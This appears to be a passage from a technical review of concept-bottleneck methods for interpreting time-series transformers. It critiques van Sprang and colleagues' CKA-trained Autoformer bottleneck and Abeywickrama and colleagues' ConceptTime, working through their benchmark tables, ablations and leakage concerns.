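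Removing the connection closes the route around the bottleneck in the encoder, but information can still reach the forecast through the decoder. Autoformer's decoder starts from its own copy of the more recent half of the input values and also receives timestamps. Unlike the output of a plain CBM, the forecast therefore doesn't depend on the bottleneck alone. The decoder can use these inputs to make up for some of what the bottleneck loses, which affects how the error scores should be interpreted.

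### What CKA counts as similar

A head or slice produces many numbers at each time step, while the hour of day is a single number. To compare them, the researchers use Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1. It takes two tables, X and Y, with one row per time step and any number of columns. After subtracting the mean from each column, the linear version of the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

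where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large when columns of X rise and fall together with columns of Y. The denominator adjusts for how much each table varies on its own.

Suppose a concept takes the values (−1, 0, 1) at three time steps and a component takes the values (−2, 0, 2). Multiplying the two values at each step and adding the products gives 4, and its square is 16. The sums of squares are 2 and 8, and their product is also 16, so CKA is 16/16 = 1. A component with the values (2, 0, −2) gives −4, which has the same square, so its score is also 1. A component with the values (−1, 1, 0) scores 0.25, and one with the values (1, −2, 1) scores 0.

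For single columns like these, CKA is the squared correlation, so it is a reasonable test of whether a unit follows the order of a person's scale. Of the three colour units that illustrated Marconato and colleagues' account, the aligned one would score 0.92 against the colour knob, the shuffled one 0.09 and the folded one 0. Like their definition, CKA allows the scale to run backwards.

CKA becomes more permissive when a component has more columns. It ignores rotation, so the hour might be spread across all the numbers in a slice without any single number following the clock. It is also insensitive to extra information that varies only a little. For the concept (−1, 0, 1), a component whose first column matches the concept exactly and whose second is (0.2, −0.4, 0.2) still scores 0.99, even though the second column is uncorrelated with the concept. A later layer could amplify that second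 column and use it for the forecast, which would be leakage of the kind that Parisini and colleagues describe. A component can therefore contain other information even when a high CKA score shows that the concept dominates it.

The score can also be too strict. Hour of day is a single number from 0 to 23, which puts 23:00 and midnight as far apart as possible even though they are only an hour apart. A component could instead store the hour as two coordinates on a 24-hour clock face. A person could read the exact hour from these coordinates, and they would probably suit daily cycles better. But over complete days their CKA with the hour number would be only 0.43, so training would push the network away from them.

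### The loss, and the contrast with a supervised bottleneck

Training minimises

(1 − α) × forecast error + α × (1 − mean CKA),

where the forecast error is the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean is over the components that have a concept. Van Sprang and colleagues set α to 0.3 for the real datasets. If the forecast error is 0.2 and the two components score 0.6 and 0.9, the mean CKA is 0.75 and the loss is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.215. Raising the weaker score from 0.6 to 0.8 would reduce the loss by 0.03, about as much as cutting the forecast error from 0.2 to 0.16.

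The same α can have quite different effects on different data, because the CKA term can never exceed 0.3 at this setting but the forecast error has no upper limit. On the illness data, where test errors are around 3.5, the forecast term probably dominates training. On data with errors below 0.2, the two terms are similar in size.

This resembles Koh and colleagues' joint training, except that their concept loss compares each unit with its label directly. A unit for bone spurs should output the labelled value, so a radiologist who disagrees can type in another one. Training with CKA requires only the right pattern of similarities between time steps, so no particular set of numbers in the hour-of-day component means "3 p.m." To correct the hour, a user has to run the network on other timestamps and copy the component's activations across.

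The models also differ in what follows the concepts. Koh and colleagues' simplest models end in a readable linear layer. Here, a third encoder layer and the decoder process the components, so nobody can read off how a change in the hour will affect the forecast. Van Sprang and colleagues acknowledge this difference in the preprint. Users know where in the model a concept should be, but they have to run experiments to find out how the model uses it.

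### Three sine waves

Before turning to real data, van Sprang and colleagues tested the method on a series whose ingredients they knew. They added together three waves:

f₁ = sin(2πt), f₂ = ½ sin(4πt + π/4), f₃ = ¼ sin(6πt + π/2) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each wave served as the concept for one attention head, with no clock or AR model, and α was 0.8.

The heads for the first two waves reached CKA scores of 0.93 and 0.97 with their targets. The third reached only 0.37, but this may not be a failure, because more than half of the variation in its target, f₃, is noise. A head that reproduced the wave perfectly and none of the noise would score about 0.44.

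The model forecasts well short of what its concepts would allow, although Van Sprang and colleagues say that it forecasts well. Its MSE is 0.36, give or take 0.17 across five training runs. On the scale of the formulas, always predicting the average would give an MSE of about 0.70, and knowing all three waves would reduce it to 0.04, the variance of the noise. If they standardised the series first, as is usual in this field, those two figures become 1 and 0.06, and the model's error is still well above the lower one.

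They also found that the error fell somewhat as α rose, until α reached 1 and the loss no longer included the forecast. They suggest that well-chosen concepts can improve a model's performance, at least when the true components are known. That seems plausible here, since the researchers made the series by adding the concepts together. The result is weaker evidence that a clock and a linear model would improve performance, since they are not the true components of road traffic.

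### Six benchmarks

The real data came from six datasets that forecasting researchers often use. The electricity data is hourly, as is the traffic data, which records the share of time that vehicles occupy sections of San Francisco Bay Area freeways. The weather data has 21 measurements taken every 10 minutes, and ETT records the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers every 15 minutes. The exchange rates are daily, and the figures for flu-like illness are weekly. The models predicted 96 steps ahead, or 24 for illness.

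The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better. In cells with two figures, the first is from the experiment with a free component and the second is from the experiment without one. Models with no bottleneck have no free component, but the researchers trained a comparison network of similar size for each experiment.

| Dataset | Attention bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | No bottleneck | Original Autoformer | AR model |
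|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.231 / 0.224 | 0.207 / 0.206 | 0.280 / 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.642 / 0.629 | 0.393 / 0.627 | 0.619 / 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.290 / 0.281 | 0.271 / 0.260 | 0.269 / 0.257 | 0.266 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.586 / 3.966 | 3.661 / 3.721 | 3.405 / 3.585 | 3.483 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rate | 0.195 / 0.208 | 0.155 / 0.158 | 0.152 / 0.152 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
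| ETT | 0.177 / 0.178 | 0.174 / 0.174 | 0.155 / 0.165 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

The feed-forward bottleneck's 0.393 on traffic is probably a copying error. It would be a remarkable improvement on every other transformer in the row. The detailed results in *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* list it as 0.393 ± 0.013, exactly the same value and spread as the cell just before it, which holds the attention bottleneck's mean absolute error (MAE). Without a free component, the feed-forward model scores 0.627, and the true figure is likely to be close to that. The preprint has the same 0.393. The Neurosymbolic AI Journal lists the manuscript as needing major revision, so it may still be possible to correct the figure.

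The other is the error of 0.280 for electricity with no bottleneck, which makes both bottlenecks look like improvements. Its spread across five runs is 0.165, against 0.006 for the comparison network in the other experiment. One failed run with an error near 0.6 and four ordinary runs near 0.2 would produce that error and spread. A fair comparison would measure the bottlenecks against 0.202 instead.

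Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck leaves performance largely unaffected. They report that a bottleneck model beats the original Autoformer on traffic, exchange rate and ETT, and comes within 5% of it on the other three datasets. The 5% figure depends on picking the better bottleneck for each dataset, since the attention version is 15% worse on electricity. The traffic result largely disappears if 0.393 is a mistake. On exchange rate and ETT, their networks without any bottleneck also beat the original by a wide margin, so the improvement must come from something other than the bottleneck. They suggest it comes from the slightly larger size of their networks.

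Comparing the bottleneck models with the researchers' own networks is more informative. Using the versions without a free component avoids both doubtful figures. Among these, the feed-forward bottleneck raises the error by about 1% to 5%, depending on the dataset, while the attention bottleneck raises it by 3% on traffic, around 10% on several other datasets and 37% on exchange rate. The conclusion is therefore fair for the feed-forward version but generous for the attention version. The manuscript reports similar results with other transformers, which *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2025) names as the standard transformer and FEDformer, another forecasting network.

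Removing the free component leaves the feed-forward errors almost unchanged, apart from the suspect traffic figure, even though every remaining component then has a concept to match. The error scores don't show why. The network may need little more than a clock and a linear forecast, the two remaining components may carry extra information alongside their concepts, or the decoder may get what it needs from its own copy of the recent values.

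Changing α on the electricity data had little effect either. Van Sprang and colleagues found errors of 0.199 with α at 0, 0.207 at 0.3, 0.200 at 0.5 and 0.199 at 0.7, with spreads of up to 0.006. The error jumped to 1.177 only when α was 1, where nothing in the loss rewards accurate forecasts. They take this as a sign that training for interpretability need not hurt performance, which seems right for this dataset. But the concepts didn't make the forecasts more accurate, since a network with the same narrow layer that wasn't trained towards any concept did just as well.

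On two of the datasets, the hour-of-day concept carries no information. Exchange rates are recorded daily and illness figures weekly, so every record has the same hour, if it has one at all. Subtracting the mean leaves a column of zeros, and the CKA formula becomes zero divided by zero. However the software handles that case, a component can't learn the time of day from a constant value. Day of week wouldn't help with weekly data either, but day of year was among the timestamps and would have suited the flu season much better. The method generates its labels automatically, but someone still has to check that a concept makes sense for the data.

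### When the simple model wins

The most surprising results are in the last column of the table, for the AR model, which was supposed to be a simple, readable stand-in for the transformer. Compared with the best transformer in the table, its error is about a fortieth as large on weather, less than a quarter on ETT, less than a third on illness and about half on exchange rate. On traffic, the AR model has a lower MSE than the transformers (leaving aside the 0.393) but a higher MAE, 0.494 against 0.388 for the original Autoformer. It does clearly worse only on electricity.

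It is plausible that a linear model would win. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared simple one-layer linear models with the forecasting transformers of the time on nine datasets. The linear models did better in every case, often by a large margin. The preprint offers a similar explanation for the AR scores, that these series contain many linear relationships.

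It seems unlikely that the AR model's errors measure the same thing as those reported in other papers. A much stronger transformer in *The Power of Architecture* (2025) has errors of 0.145 on weather, 0.163 on ETT and 1.156 on illness at the same forecast lengths. The AR model's weather error is 0.006, about 24 times lower. In *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics* (2025), a linear model called NLinear has errors of about 0.22 on weather and 0.16 on electricity for forecasts of 192 steps. The AR model therefore appears to be far better than a good linear model on weather but three times worse on electricity, even though it had to predict only half as far ahead there, which is easier.

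There are at least two possible explanations. Van Sprang and colleagues describe the AR model as predicting the next value, so they may have scored it one step ahead each time, giving it the true readings up to that point. The weather task would then be easy, because the model would only have to predict the temperature ten minutes ahead. But predicting electricity use one hour ahead should be easy too, and that is where the AR model does worst. Alternatively, they may have scored it on one variable from each dataset, while the transformers had to predict all of them. A single variable can be much easier or harder to predict than the average. In the original Autoformer experiments, the error on ETT was 0.255 for all variables together and 0.065 for one alone. This explanation would fit the pattern better, but it is still a guess. The AR model's results can't safely be compared with the others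 until someone reruns it on exactly the transformers' task.

If the scores are comparable, they undermine the case for the bottleneck on most of these datasets. The AR model would then be the better choice for an interpretable weather forecast, because its weights can be inspected and its errors are far smaller. Van Sprang and colleagues note that others have seen simple models beat transformers, but they regard that debate as outside the scope of a paper about making transformers interpretable. This limit is reasonable for a method that might be applied elsewhere, but it leaves the method without a good demonstration. The transformer's complexity is clearly justified only on the electricity benchmark, which is fortunately also the one they examine most closely.

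If the scores were comparable, it would also be unclear whether the AR component contains a forecast. If it contained a weather forecast with an error of 0.006, the later layers would only have to pass that forecast on. Yet the bottleneck models' errors on weather are between 0.26 and 0.29, no better than those of a network without an AR component. One reason could be that CKA needs an AR value for every time step in the input window. The component may therefore learn to follow the AR model's output for readings already in the input window, rather than a forecast of the next 96.

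## Whether the clock and forecast components mean what they are said to mean

To show that the components hold their intended concepts, van Sprang and colleagues report similarity scores, plot each component's contribution to a forecast, and run an experiment in which they give the network the wrong time. Nearly all this evidence comes from the electricity data and from models with a free component.

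### Similarity on the electricity data

After training, the researchers used three batches of 32 test windows to calculate the CKA between each concept and each part of the encoder. In the feed-forward version, the AR component scored 0.80 with the AR model's output, and the hour component scored 0.99 with the hour of day. In a network without a bottleneck, no part of the encoder scored above 0.39 with the AR output or 0.35 with the hour. Training therefore had a large effect on what these components contain.

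In the 2024 preprint, van Sprang and colleagues reported only 0.61 and 0.77 for the same two components. The later scores are probably higher because the loss gave more weight to similarity, not because the method had improved. The manuscript lists this weight, α, as 0.3, but every score in its chart matches one labeled α = 0.7 in the preprint. The mistake matters little because the forecast error on electricity was no worse at 0.7.

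The preprint's scores for other values of α are more informative than the headline figures. The last column below gives the highest score in the encoder layer after the bottleneck, which no part of the loss pushes towards the clock.

| α | AR component with AR output | Hour component with hour | Free component with hour | Next layer with hour (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
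| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

When α = 1, the loss does not depend on the forecast, but the network's two trained components still match their concepts about as well as they do when α is 0.5 or 0.7. A high score for this match is therefore not evidence that the network uses a concept to make its forecast.

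The same row shows that a layer after the bottleneck can score well without learning the concept. At α = 1, nothing after the bottleneck affects the loss, so the next layer keeps its random starting weights. All three of its parts still score between 0.76 and 0.80 with the hour, just from processing what the bottleneck passes on. Van Sprang and colleagues infer from rising scores that other parts of the encoder "also learn to represent" the concepts, but the 0.86 at α = 0.7 could arise in much the same way as the scores at α = 1.

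The AR component's score of 0.80 also needs a baseline, because electricity use follows a daily cycle and a clock alone will resemble a forecast of it. The hour component is almost a pure clock and scores 0.34 with the AR output, so 0.80 is well above what the time of day could explain. However, the AR component scores only 0.12 with the hour, which suggests that it has a weaker daily cycle than the AR output it is supposed to match. Perhaps the hour component already supplies that part of the pattern.

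The case is weaker for the attention version, where the head trained towards the AR model scored only slightly higher than heads that were not. The AR component scored 0.58, the free component scored 0.52 with the same AR output, and the heads in the layer before the bottleneck scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

### Where the AR output goes missing

On traffic, the feed-forward version matches both concepts closely, with scores of 0.96 for the AR component and 0.98 for the hour component. The concepts overlap considerably there, since the hour component also scores 0.60 with the AR output. On the other datasets, the AR component matches the AR output poorly, scoring 0.18 on weather, 0.02 on ETT and 0.01 on exchange rate. The hour component scores higher, at 0.67 on weather and 0.72 on ETT.

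The pattern is even stranger in the attention version, where almost any part of the model before the bottleneck scores higher with the AR output than the component named after that output does. On the exchange rate data, the heads in the first encoder layer score 0.85 with the AR output, while the head trained to resemble it scores 0.06. On ETT, the scores are 0.57 and 0.00.

A likely explanation is that Autoformer's encoder discards the slow trend after every attention block and every feed-forward block. A linear forecast of an exchange rate is mostly trend, because tomorrow's rate is usually close to today's. The heads in the first layer process the series before any trend is removed, so they can resemble the AR output. Before the series reaches the bottleneck, the encoder has removed most of what the AR component should match. The feed-forward version fits this explanation because its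 first-layer slices come after one round of trend removal, and they score only 0.01 on ETT.

If this is right, changing α won't help much, and the AR model is a poor choice of concept for that part of Autoformer on any series with a strong trend. A bottleneck model may also forecast exchange rates about as well as an ordinary network, but that is little evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable when the AR component doesn't resemble the AR model and the hour is constant.

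### Decoding one component at a time

Van Sprang and colleagues used the Decoder Lens to see what a component contributes to a forecast, which a CKA score doesn't show. This method skips the remaining encoder layers and passes an intermediate result straight to the decoder. They kept one component of the feed-forward bottleneck, set the other two to zero (which is close to their average value), and plotted the resulting forecast.

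The AR component produced a smooth forecast with the right daily rhythm, much like the AR model's own. The hour component also produced a regular daily pattern. The free component seemed to carry finer detail, such as a small second peak in the forecast. When the rest of the network ran as usual with only the free component left in the bottleneck, the forecast again contained many rapid changes.

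These plots are suggestive, but the decoder also receives the recent readings and timestamps directly, so it might produce a daily rhythm even without useful input from the encoder. Plotting the forecast with all three components set to zero would test this. Without that control, it is hard to know how much of the rhythm in the AR plot comes from the AR component, especially as the component's similarity to the hour is so low. The decoder may also behave oddly here, because it was trained on the output of the last encoder layer, not on one slice of an earlier layer.

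In a 2025 poster, van Sprang and colleagues describe the parts of the model without targets, such as the free component, as able to learn "other, undefined concepts". So people chose two of the model's concepts in advance but have to interpret the third component afterwards. "Rapid changes" is a hypothesis about this component, based on a few plots. One could test it by smoothing the input series and checking whether the component's activity falls.

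Even if the description is correct, the free component may still depend on the clock, because a second peak that appears at the same time every day also depends on the hour. A component that closely follows a number rising from 0 to 23 is poorly suited to representing two peaks in a day, so the free component may supply the parts of the daily cycle that this number represents badly. The free component's score of 0.45 with the hour is compatible with this, although an untrained layer can score higher.

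### Giving the network the wrong time

The most persuasive evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one run into another and see how the output changes. Van Sprang and colleagues shifted the input timestamps by between 1 and 23 hours and left the electricity readings alone. With a five-hour shift, for example, a reading from 8 a.m. might be labelled as 1 p.m. They then ran the network on the correct timestamps and copied the hour component's activations from that run into the run with the wrong timestamps. The other two components kept the values computed from the wrong timestamps.

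In the feed-forward version, this brought the forecast error back almost to its original level for every shift. Only the hour component changed, so if the AR and free components had also been passing on much information from the timestamps, the wrong time would still have hurt the forecast. Unlike a CKA score, the test measures whether the model uses a component, and it is good evidence that, within the encoder, information from the timestamps affects the forecast mainly through the hour component.

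The other components may still contain information about the time of day. Electricity demand rises in the morning and falls at night, and the experiment did not alter the electricity readings. The free component could therefore estimate the hour from those readings, and its estimate would be the same whatever the timestamps were.

Van Sprang and colleagues also conclude that the models use the hour only in the bottleneck and not in other encoder layers, because they intervened only in the bottleneck. This conclusion is too strong, since the next encoder layer processes the hour component's output, and the patch could not have improved the forecast unless later parts of the network had used that output. Their experiment does usefully identify a place where timestamp information enters those later parts.

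Autoformer's decoder takes the timestamps of the future steps as a separate input. The manuscript describes shifting only the input timestamps, and its formal description of the method leaves out the decoder. The decoder therefore probably still had the correct times for the steps it was predicting, though it isn't clear what happened to its copy of the recent input timestamps. If it did have the correct future times, the experiment shows how wrong times in the encoder affect a forecast when the decoder has the right ones. It can't show that the whole model gets its information about time from the hour component, and it doesn't cover the more realistic fault of a clock that is wrong for both the past and the future.

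The experiment's value is as a test of what the component does, although the preprint presents it partly as a practical tool. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the timestamps in new data have shifted can intervene in the bottleneck instead of retraining the model. But the intervention requires a second run with the correct timestamps, and anyone who has those can feed them directly to the network.

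The attention version did less well on that test. In the 2024 preprint, the intervention made its forecasts worse for small shifts. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that attention heads may represent time in a more complicated way, so replacing one has unforeseen effects. The manuscript discusses only the feed-forward result.

This failure matters because the hour head in the attention version scored 0.99 with the clock, while the preprint's feed-forward component scored only 0.77. If both interventions used the preprint's usual α of 0.3, correcting the time worked less well in the component that matched the clock more closely. The free head, which scored 0.67 with the hour, may be part of the reason, because it might still hold the wrong time after the intervention corrects the hour head. When the shift is only an hour or two, that disagreement could do more damage than the original error.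 This is a guess, but patching both heads together would test it.

Two more controls would strengthen the feed-forward result. One is to patch the free component instead of the hour component, which should have little effect. The other is to run the same test on a network trained with α = 0, which would show whether the training created this separation or the narrow layer would have produced it anyway. There is no equivalent experiment for the AR component, so the plots are the only evidence that the forecast depends on it.

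### Copies of things the network already has

Unlike the concepts in the bird and knee models, the hour and the AR model's output don't have to be detected by a network. A network has to learn to detect black wings because nobody will label the wings in a new photograph, whereas every new record comes with its hour, and the AR model can produce its output for any new window. This is true of both concepts, even though everybody knows what an hour is and there is no everyday word for the output of an AR model.

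The bottleneck adds no information about the hour, because Autoformer already mixes the timestamps with the readings before the first layer. It is still useful because, after training, the hour can be found and replaced at a known place in the encoder. Without the bottleneck, information about time could be spread across the whole layer.

A more direct design would keep the timestamps out of the earlier encoder layers and put the hour itself into the bottleneck, where a user could read it and type in a different one. The AR output could be inserted in the same way. Training a component to be similar to the concept instead lets the network store the concept in whatever form helps it forecast, along with some extra information. That may well improve accuracy, but it also risks leakage, so it would be worth comparing the two designs. The training method has a clearer purpose for concepts that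 are available only during training.

The AR component may also match the AR model's outputs without calculating them the same way. The AR model is readable because of its weights, but training compares only the outputs. If electricity use were exactly the same every day, a model that copied the reading from 24 hours earlier and one that copied the reading from 48 hours earlier would make identical forecasts, and the CKA between them would be 1. If a public holiday then changed the pattern, their forecasts for the next day would differ. A component can likewise match the AR output on ordinary days while calculating it differently, and the AR model's weights would then be a misleading explanation of the component. At a similarity of 0.80, the outputs don't fully match even on the test data.

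De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that readable weights are not enough. They distinguish structural opacity, where people can't follow a model's calculations, from semantic opacity, where people can't express those calculations in terms that mean something to them. In their example, an engineer who monitors a machine thinks about overheating, thermal stress and wear. A linear model of the machine's hidden states might be easy to follow mathematically without using any of these concepts. They argue that a simple mechanism is sufficient only when its input variables are the ones the user already reasons with.

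By that standard, the AR concept depends heavily on the dataset and the user. The electricity model's inputs are consumption measurements, which an analyst at a power company understands. For her, "Tomorrow at noon will be much like today at noon" is a good explanation. But if she needs to know whether a heatwave or a factory closure is behind the forecast, she can't find out from the AR weights. De Felice and colleagues single out financial and physiological data as areas where understanding often relies on more abstract quantities than the raw measurements. One of the six benchmarks, exchange rates, is financial.

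Their own standard may be too demanding. They define alignment as equality between the model's variable and the human concept, which a component trained to be "similar, but not identical" fails by design. However, they also allow for a translation from one to the other. An easy improvement for the hour component would be to fit a simple formula that converts its activations into an hour, then report its typical error in minutes or hours on new data. Most users would find a typical error of ten minutes much more meaningful than a CKA of 0.99.

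### Whether two general concepts are enough

Van Sprang and colleagues say their main limitation is that someone has to choose the concepts before training, which might require domain knowledge. Values for those concepts must also be available during training. They reply that general concepts such as the AR model and the hour of day "are sufficient", though they would like others to try more specific ones.

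The forecast errors are weak evidence that the components mean what they are said to mean, since a bottleneck trained without any concept was just as accurate on the electricity dataset. The similarity scores count against the claim that these concepts are enough to make a forecaster interpretable, because both components clearly resemble their concepts only on the electricity and traffic datasets.

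In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) see the need to choose concepts in advance as a more basic problem. They group the Amsterdam model with methods that need a predefined vocabulary, and point out that some patterns in a series vary in length and are hard to name before anyone has found them. A fixed list of concepts can't include those patterns. The free component can hold them, but it lumps them together with everything else that has no name.

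Van Sprang and colleagues did not ask anyone to use the explanations, so we don't know whether the bottleneck helps a person understand a forecast. Of the three checks for a meaningful concept, both components pass the one about definitions, although the AR component often doesn't match its definition. No one can predict a component's value until there is an agreed way to read it.

The remaining check is whether a person can predict the effect of changing a concept, and it would be fairly easy to run for the hour component. The experimenters could start with the correct timestamps, replace the hour component's activations with those from three hours later, and ask people in advance how the forecast will change. Most would probably expect the evening peak to arrive three hours early. The published experiment measured only the size of the error, so it doesn't show whether the peak would move.

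## Concepts made by clustering a forecaster's predictions and errors

Van Sprang and colleagues had to decide before training that their forecaster should have a concept for the hour of day. Abeywickrama and colleagues built ConceptTime, a system that derives its concepts without anyone choosing them. A statistical model sorts short stretches of a signal into groups, and each group counts as a concept. ConceptTime classifies series instead of forecasting them. For example, it uses about one second of brain activity from an electroencephalogram (EEG) to detect whether the patient is having a seizure.

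Finding recurring patterns in a signal requires knowing where each one starts and stops, but those boundaries are hard to mark without knowing the patterns. Many earlier methods cut the signal into equal windows or begin with a fixed list of concepts. Abeywickrama and colleagues instead use one forecaster to decide where to cut, then describe the pieces by its predictions and errors.

### From a signal to a sequence of concepts

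Abeywickrama and colleagues first train a small transformer on the series without their class labels. At each time step, it predicts a bell curve for the next value in each channel, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that estimates the likely size of the error. An extra penalty during training keeps σ in line with the size of the actual errors. They then freeze the forecaster so that later steps can't change it.

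The surprise at a time step is the negative log-likelihood of the value that actually came, leaving out a constant. For one channel, it is

s = ½ [log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²],

and with several channels it is the average over them. Suppose the forecaster predicts a temperature of 20 degrees and the reading is 23. If σ was 1, the surprise is ½(0 + 9) = 4.5. If σ was 3, it is ½(2.2 + 1) = 1.6. The miss is the same size, but the confident forecast produces almost three times as much surprise.

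The first term of the formula rises with uncertainty, even when the forecast is correct. The formula therefore doesn't quite match Abeywickrama and colleagues' statement that surprise is high precisely when the forecaster was confident and wrong. If the reading had been exactly 20, the surprise would have been 0 with σ at 1, and 1.1 with σ at 3. A correct but uncertain forecast can thus score higher than a confident forecast that misses by a degree, which scores 0.5. Some of the cuts may fall in stretches that are just noisy.

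Dynamic programming, which finds the best combination of choices without trying them all, places a fixed number of cuts where their total surprise is highest. Each segment must be between 8 and 40 time steps long, so two large surprises three steps apart can't both become cuts. The algorithm therefore has to choose all the cuts together instead of taking the highest peaks one by one.

Each segment then gets a signature of 2C + 13 statistics, where C is the number of channels. Two statistics per channel are the average predicted mean and variance, and one more is the logarithm of the segment's length. Eight describe the shape of the errors divided by σ, including their main frequency and how often they cross zero. The remaining four describe how the surprise changes over the segment, including where it peaks. A segment of single-channel EEG has 15 statistics, and a segment of nine-channel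 smartphone motion data has 31.

A Gaussian mixture model, which treats the signatures as a set of overlapping clouds, groups them into 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The centre of each cloud is the concept's prototype. Each segment gets a share of every concept based on its distances from the prototypes. For example, if there were only two prototypes, at distances of 1 and 2, and the setting that controls the sharpness of the shares were 1, the segment would get 0.73 of the nearer concept and 0.27 of the other.

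The classifier receives the shares for all the segments in order, and it is the only part that learns from class labels. Abeywickrama and colleagues call it lightweight, with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 parameters. But they also describe it as a two-layer transformer of width 64, which would normally have more than 30,000 weights in its attention blocks alone. At either size, a person can't read it as a list of weights, the way they can read the linear predictor in Koh and colleagues' simplest models.

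### How accurate it is

The table compares ConceptTime with the best competitor of each kind. UCI-HAR contains motion data from people doing activities such as walking, sitting and lying down, and Sleep-EDF contains EEG from five stages of sleep. The last row averages ten datasets from a public archive. Each cell shows the accuracy with all the training labels, then with 1% of them.

| Dataset | ConceptTime | Best other interpretable method | Best black box |
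|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-HAR | 88.9% / 74.6% | 84.1% / 73.9% | 97.3% / 86.6% |
| Epilepsy | 98.4% / 97.9% | 96.9% / 91.7% | 98.3% / 95.4% |
| Sleep-EDF | 78.2% / 70.2% | 71.4% / 68.6% | 85.9% / 79.5% |
| Ten-dataset average | 71.8% / 58.5% | 59.8% / 54.7% | 75.4% / 62.4% |

ConceptTime does better than the other interpretable methods throughout. With all the labels, it equals the best black box on Epilepsy and trails by 3.5 to 8.4 points on the other datasets. Its most impressive result is on Epilepsy with 1% of the labels, or 92 examples.

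Only about a fifth of the Epilepsy examples are seizures, so a model that always answered "no seizure" would be right about 80% of the time. Several competitors scored below that, including one that reached only 76% with every label available, which suggests they were poorly tuned. The examples are also short pieces of longer recordings. If pieces of one recording ended up in both the training and test data, the reported accuracy would be a poor guide to performance on a new patient.

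Abeywickrama and colleagues ran a stricter comparison in which every method received the same labelled examples. ConceptTime's lead over the best black box on Epilepsy fell from 2.5 points to 1.3. They also trained a version's forecaster and mixture model on the same 92 examples as its classifier, and it still reached 96.2%. On UCI-HAR, ConceptTime reached 65.7% in the stricter comparison, against 86.3% for the best black box. Its advantage with few labels therefore seems limited to some datasets, and on Epilepsy much of it may come from how easy the task is.

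### Prediction errors or simple averages

Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute ConceptTime's accuracy to deviations from the forecast, but the full comparison suggests a different explanation. Their main evidence is an experiment on UCI-HAR in which they kept the segments and the number of concepts fixed but changed the statistics in the signature. Accuracy was 42.7% with statistics about the shape of the raw signal and 87.7% with statistics from the forecaster.

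| Statistics in the signature | UCI-HAR | Epilepsy | Sleep-EDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the raw signal | 42.7% | 94.6% | 59.0% |
| Averages of the forecasts | 87.7% | 96.4% | 74.4% |
| Averages of the forecasts, plus errors and surprise | 85.7% | 98.0% | 74.8% |

The 87.7% comes from the averages alone, which don't include prediction errors or surprise. Adding the statistics that do measure deviation lowered accuracy by two points on UCI-HAR, and raised it by 1.6 points on Epilepsy and 0.4 on Sleep-EDF. So most of the gain over raw shape doesn't come from measuring deviation.

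This result may not require a forecaster. A good forecaster's next-step predictions, averaged over a segment, will be close to the average of the signal. In motion data, the average acceleration along each axis shows which way gravity is pulling on the phone, which would help distinguish lying down from standing. The raw-shape statistics mostly ignore the average level. One could check this explanation by clustering the mean and variance of the raw signal in each channel. If that also gave about 87%, the concepts on this dataset would be closer to "phone upright and moving a lot" than to surprise, and they would be easier to explain to a user.

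Surprise is not essential for choosing the cuts either. Two other measures of change in the forecasts gave accuracies within 1.8 points of those from surprise on all three datasets, and one of them did slightly better on UCI-HAR. But using the forecaster to place the cuts seems to help, because accuracy on that dataset was 5.6 points lower with equal-length segments.

### Signals that fit no concept

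The shares may not show that a segment resembles none of the concepts. A segment at distances of 11 and 12 from two prototypes gets the same shares, 0.73 and 0.27, as one at distances of 1 and 2. ConceptTime therefore also calculates a fidelity score, which falls as the average distance to the nearest prototype grows. A user could treat a low score as a warning that the signal is out of distribution (unlike the training data).

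Abeywickrama and colleagues added noise to the UCI-HAR test signals and measured how well the score separated noisy signals from clean ones. They used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen noisy signal gets a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score's AUROC rose from 0.86 with mild noise to 0.99 with strong noise, while the AUROC for the classifier's confidence stayed near 0.5.

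The results were weaker on a more realistic problem. The researchers trained ConceptTime on vibration-type recordings of machine bearings under one of four operating conditions, then used its score to flag recordings from another. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the classifier's confidence. Catching 95% of the unfamiliar recordings would also mean falsely flagging 72% of the familiar ones.

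A high fidelity score also doesn't mean the answer is right. The classifier's confidence worked much better than fidelity for ranking ConceptTime's own mistakes on Epilepsy. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that a high score could falsely reassure people, since a familiar pattern can still lead to a wrong classification.

### Whether concepts formed without labels can leak

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe their concepts as immune to leakage because neither the forecaster nor the mixture model receives class labels. This rules out the leakage that joint training can cause, since the classifier's errors change only the classifier. The evidence better supports the more modest claim in an appendix that the design avoids one possible source of leakage.

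Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in graded concept values even without joint training, and this design doesn't rule it out. If two segments both belong mainly to concept 2, one with a share of 0.73 and the other with 0.95, the classifier can use the difference.

The shares may preserve almost the whole signature. Comparing the shares of two concepts gives the difference between the segment's distances to their prototypes, and 32 concepts give 31 independent differences. A signature has 15 statistics for the EEG data and 31 for the motion data, so in principle one could work back from the shares to the signature. In practice, rounding would lose some of it, because many of the shares are probably close to zero. Eight concepts would give too few differences to recover the signature.

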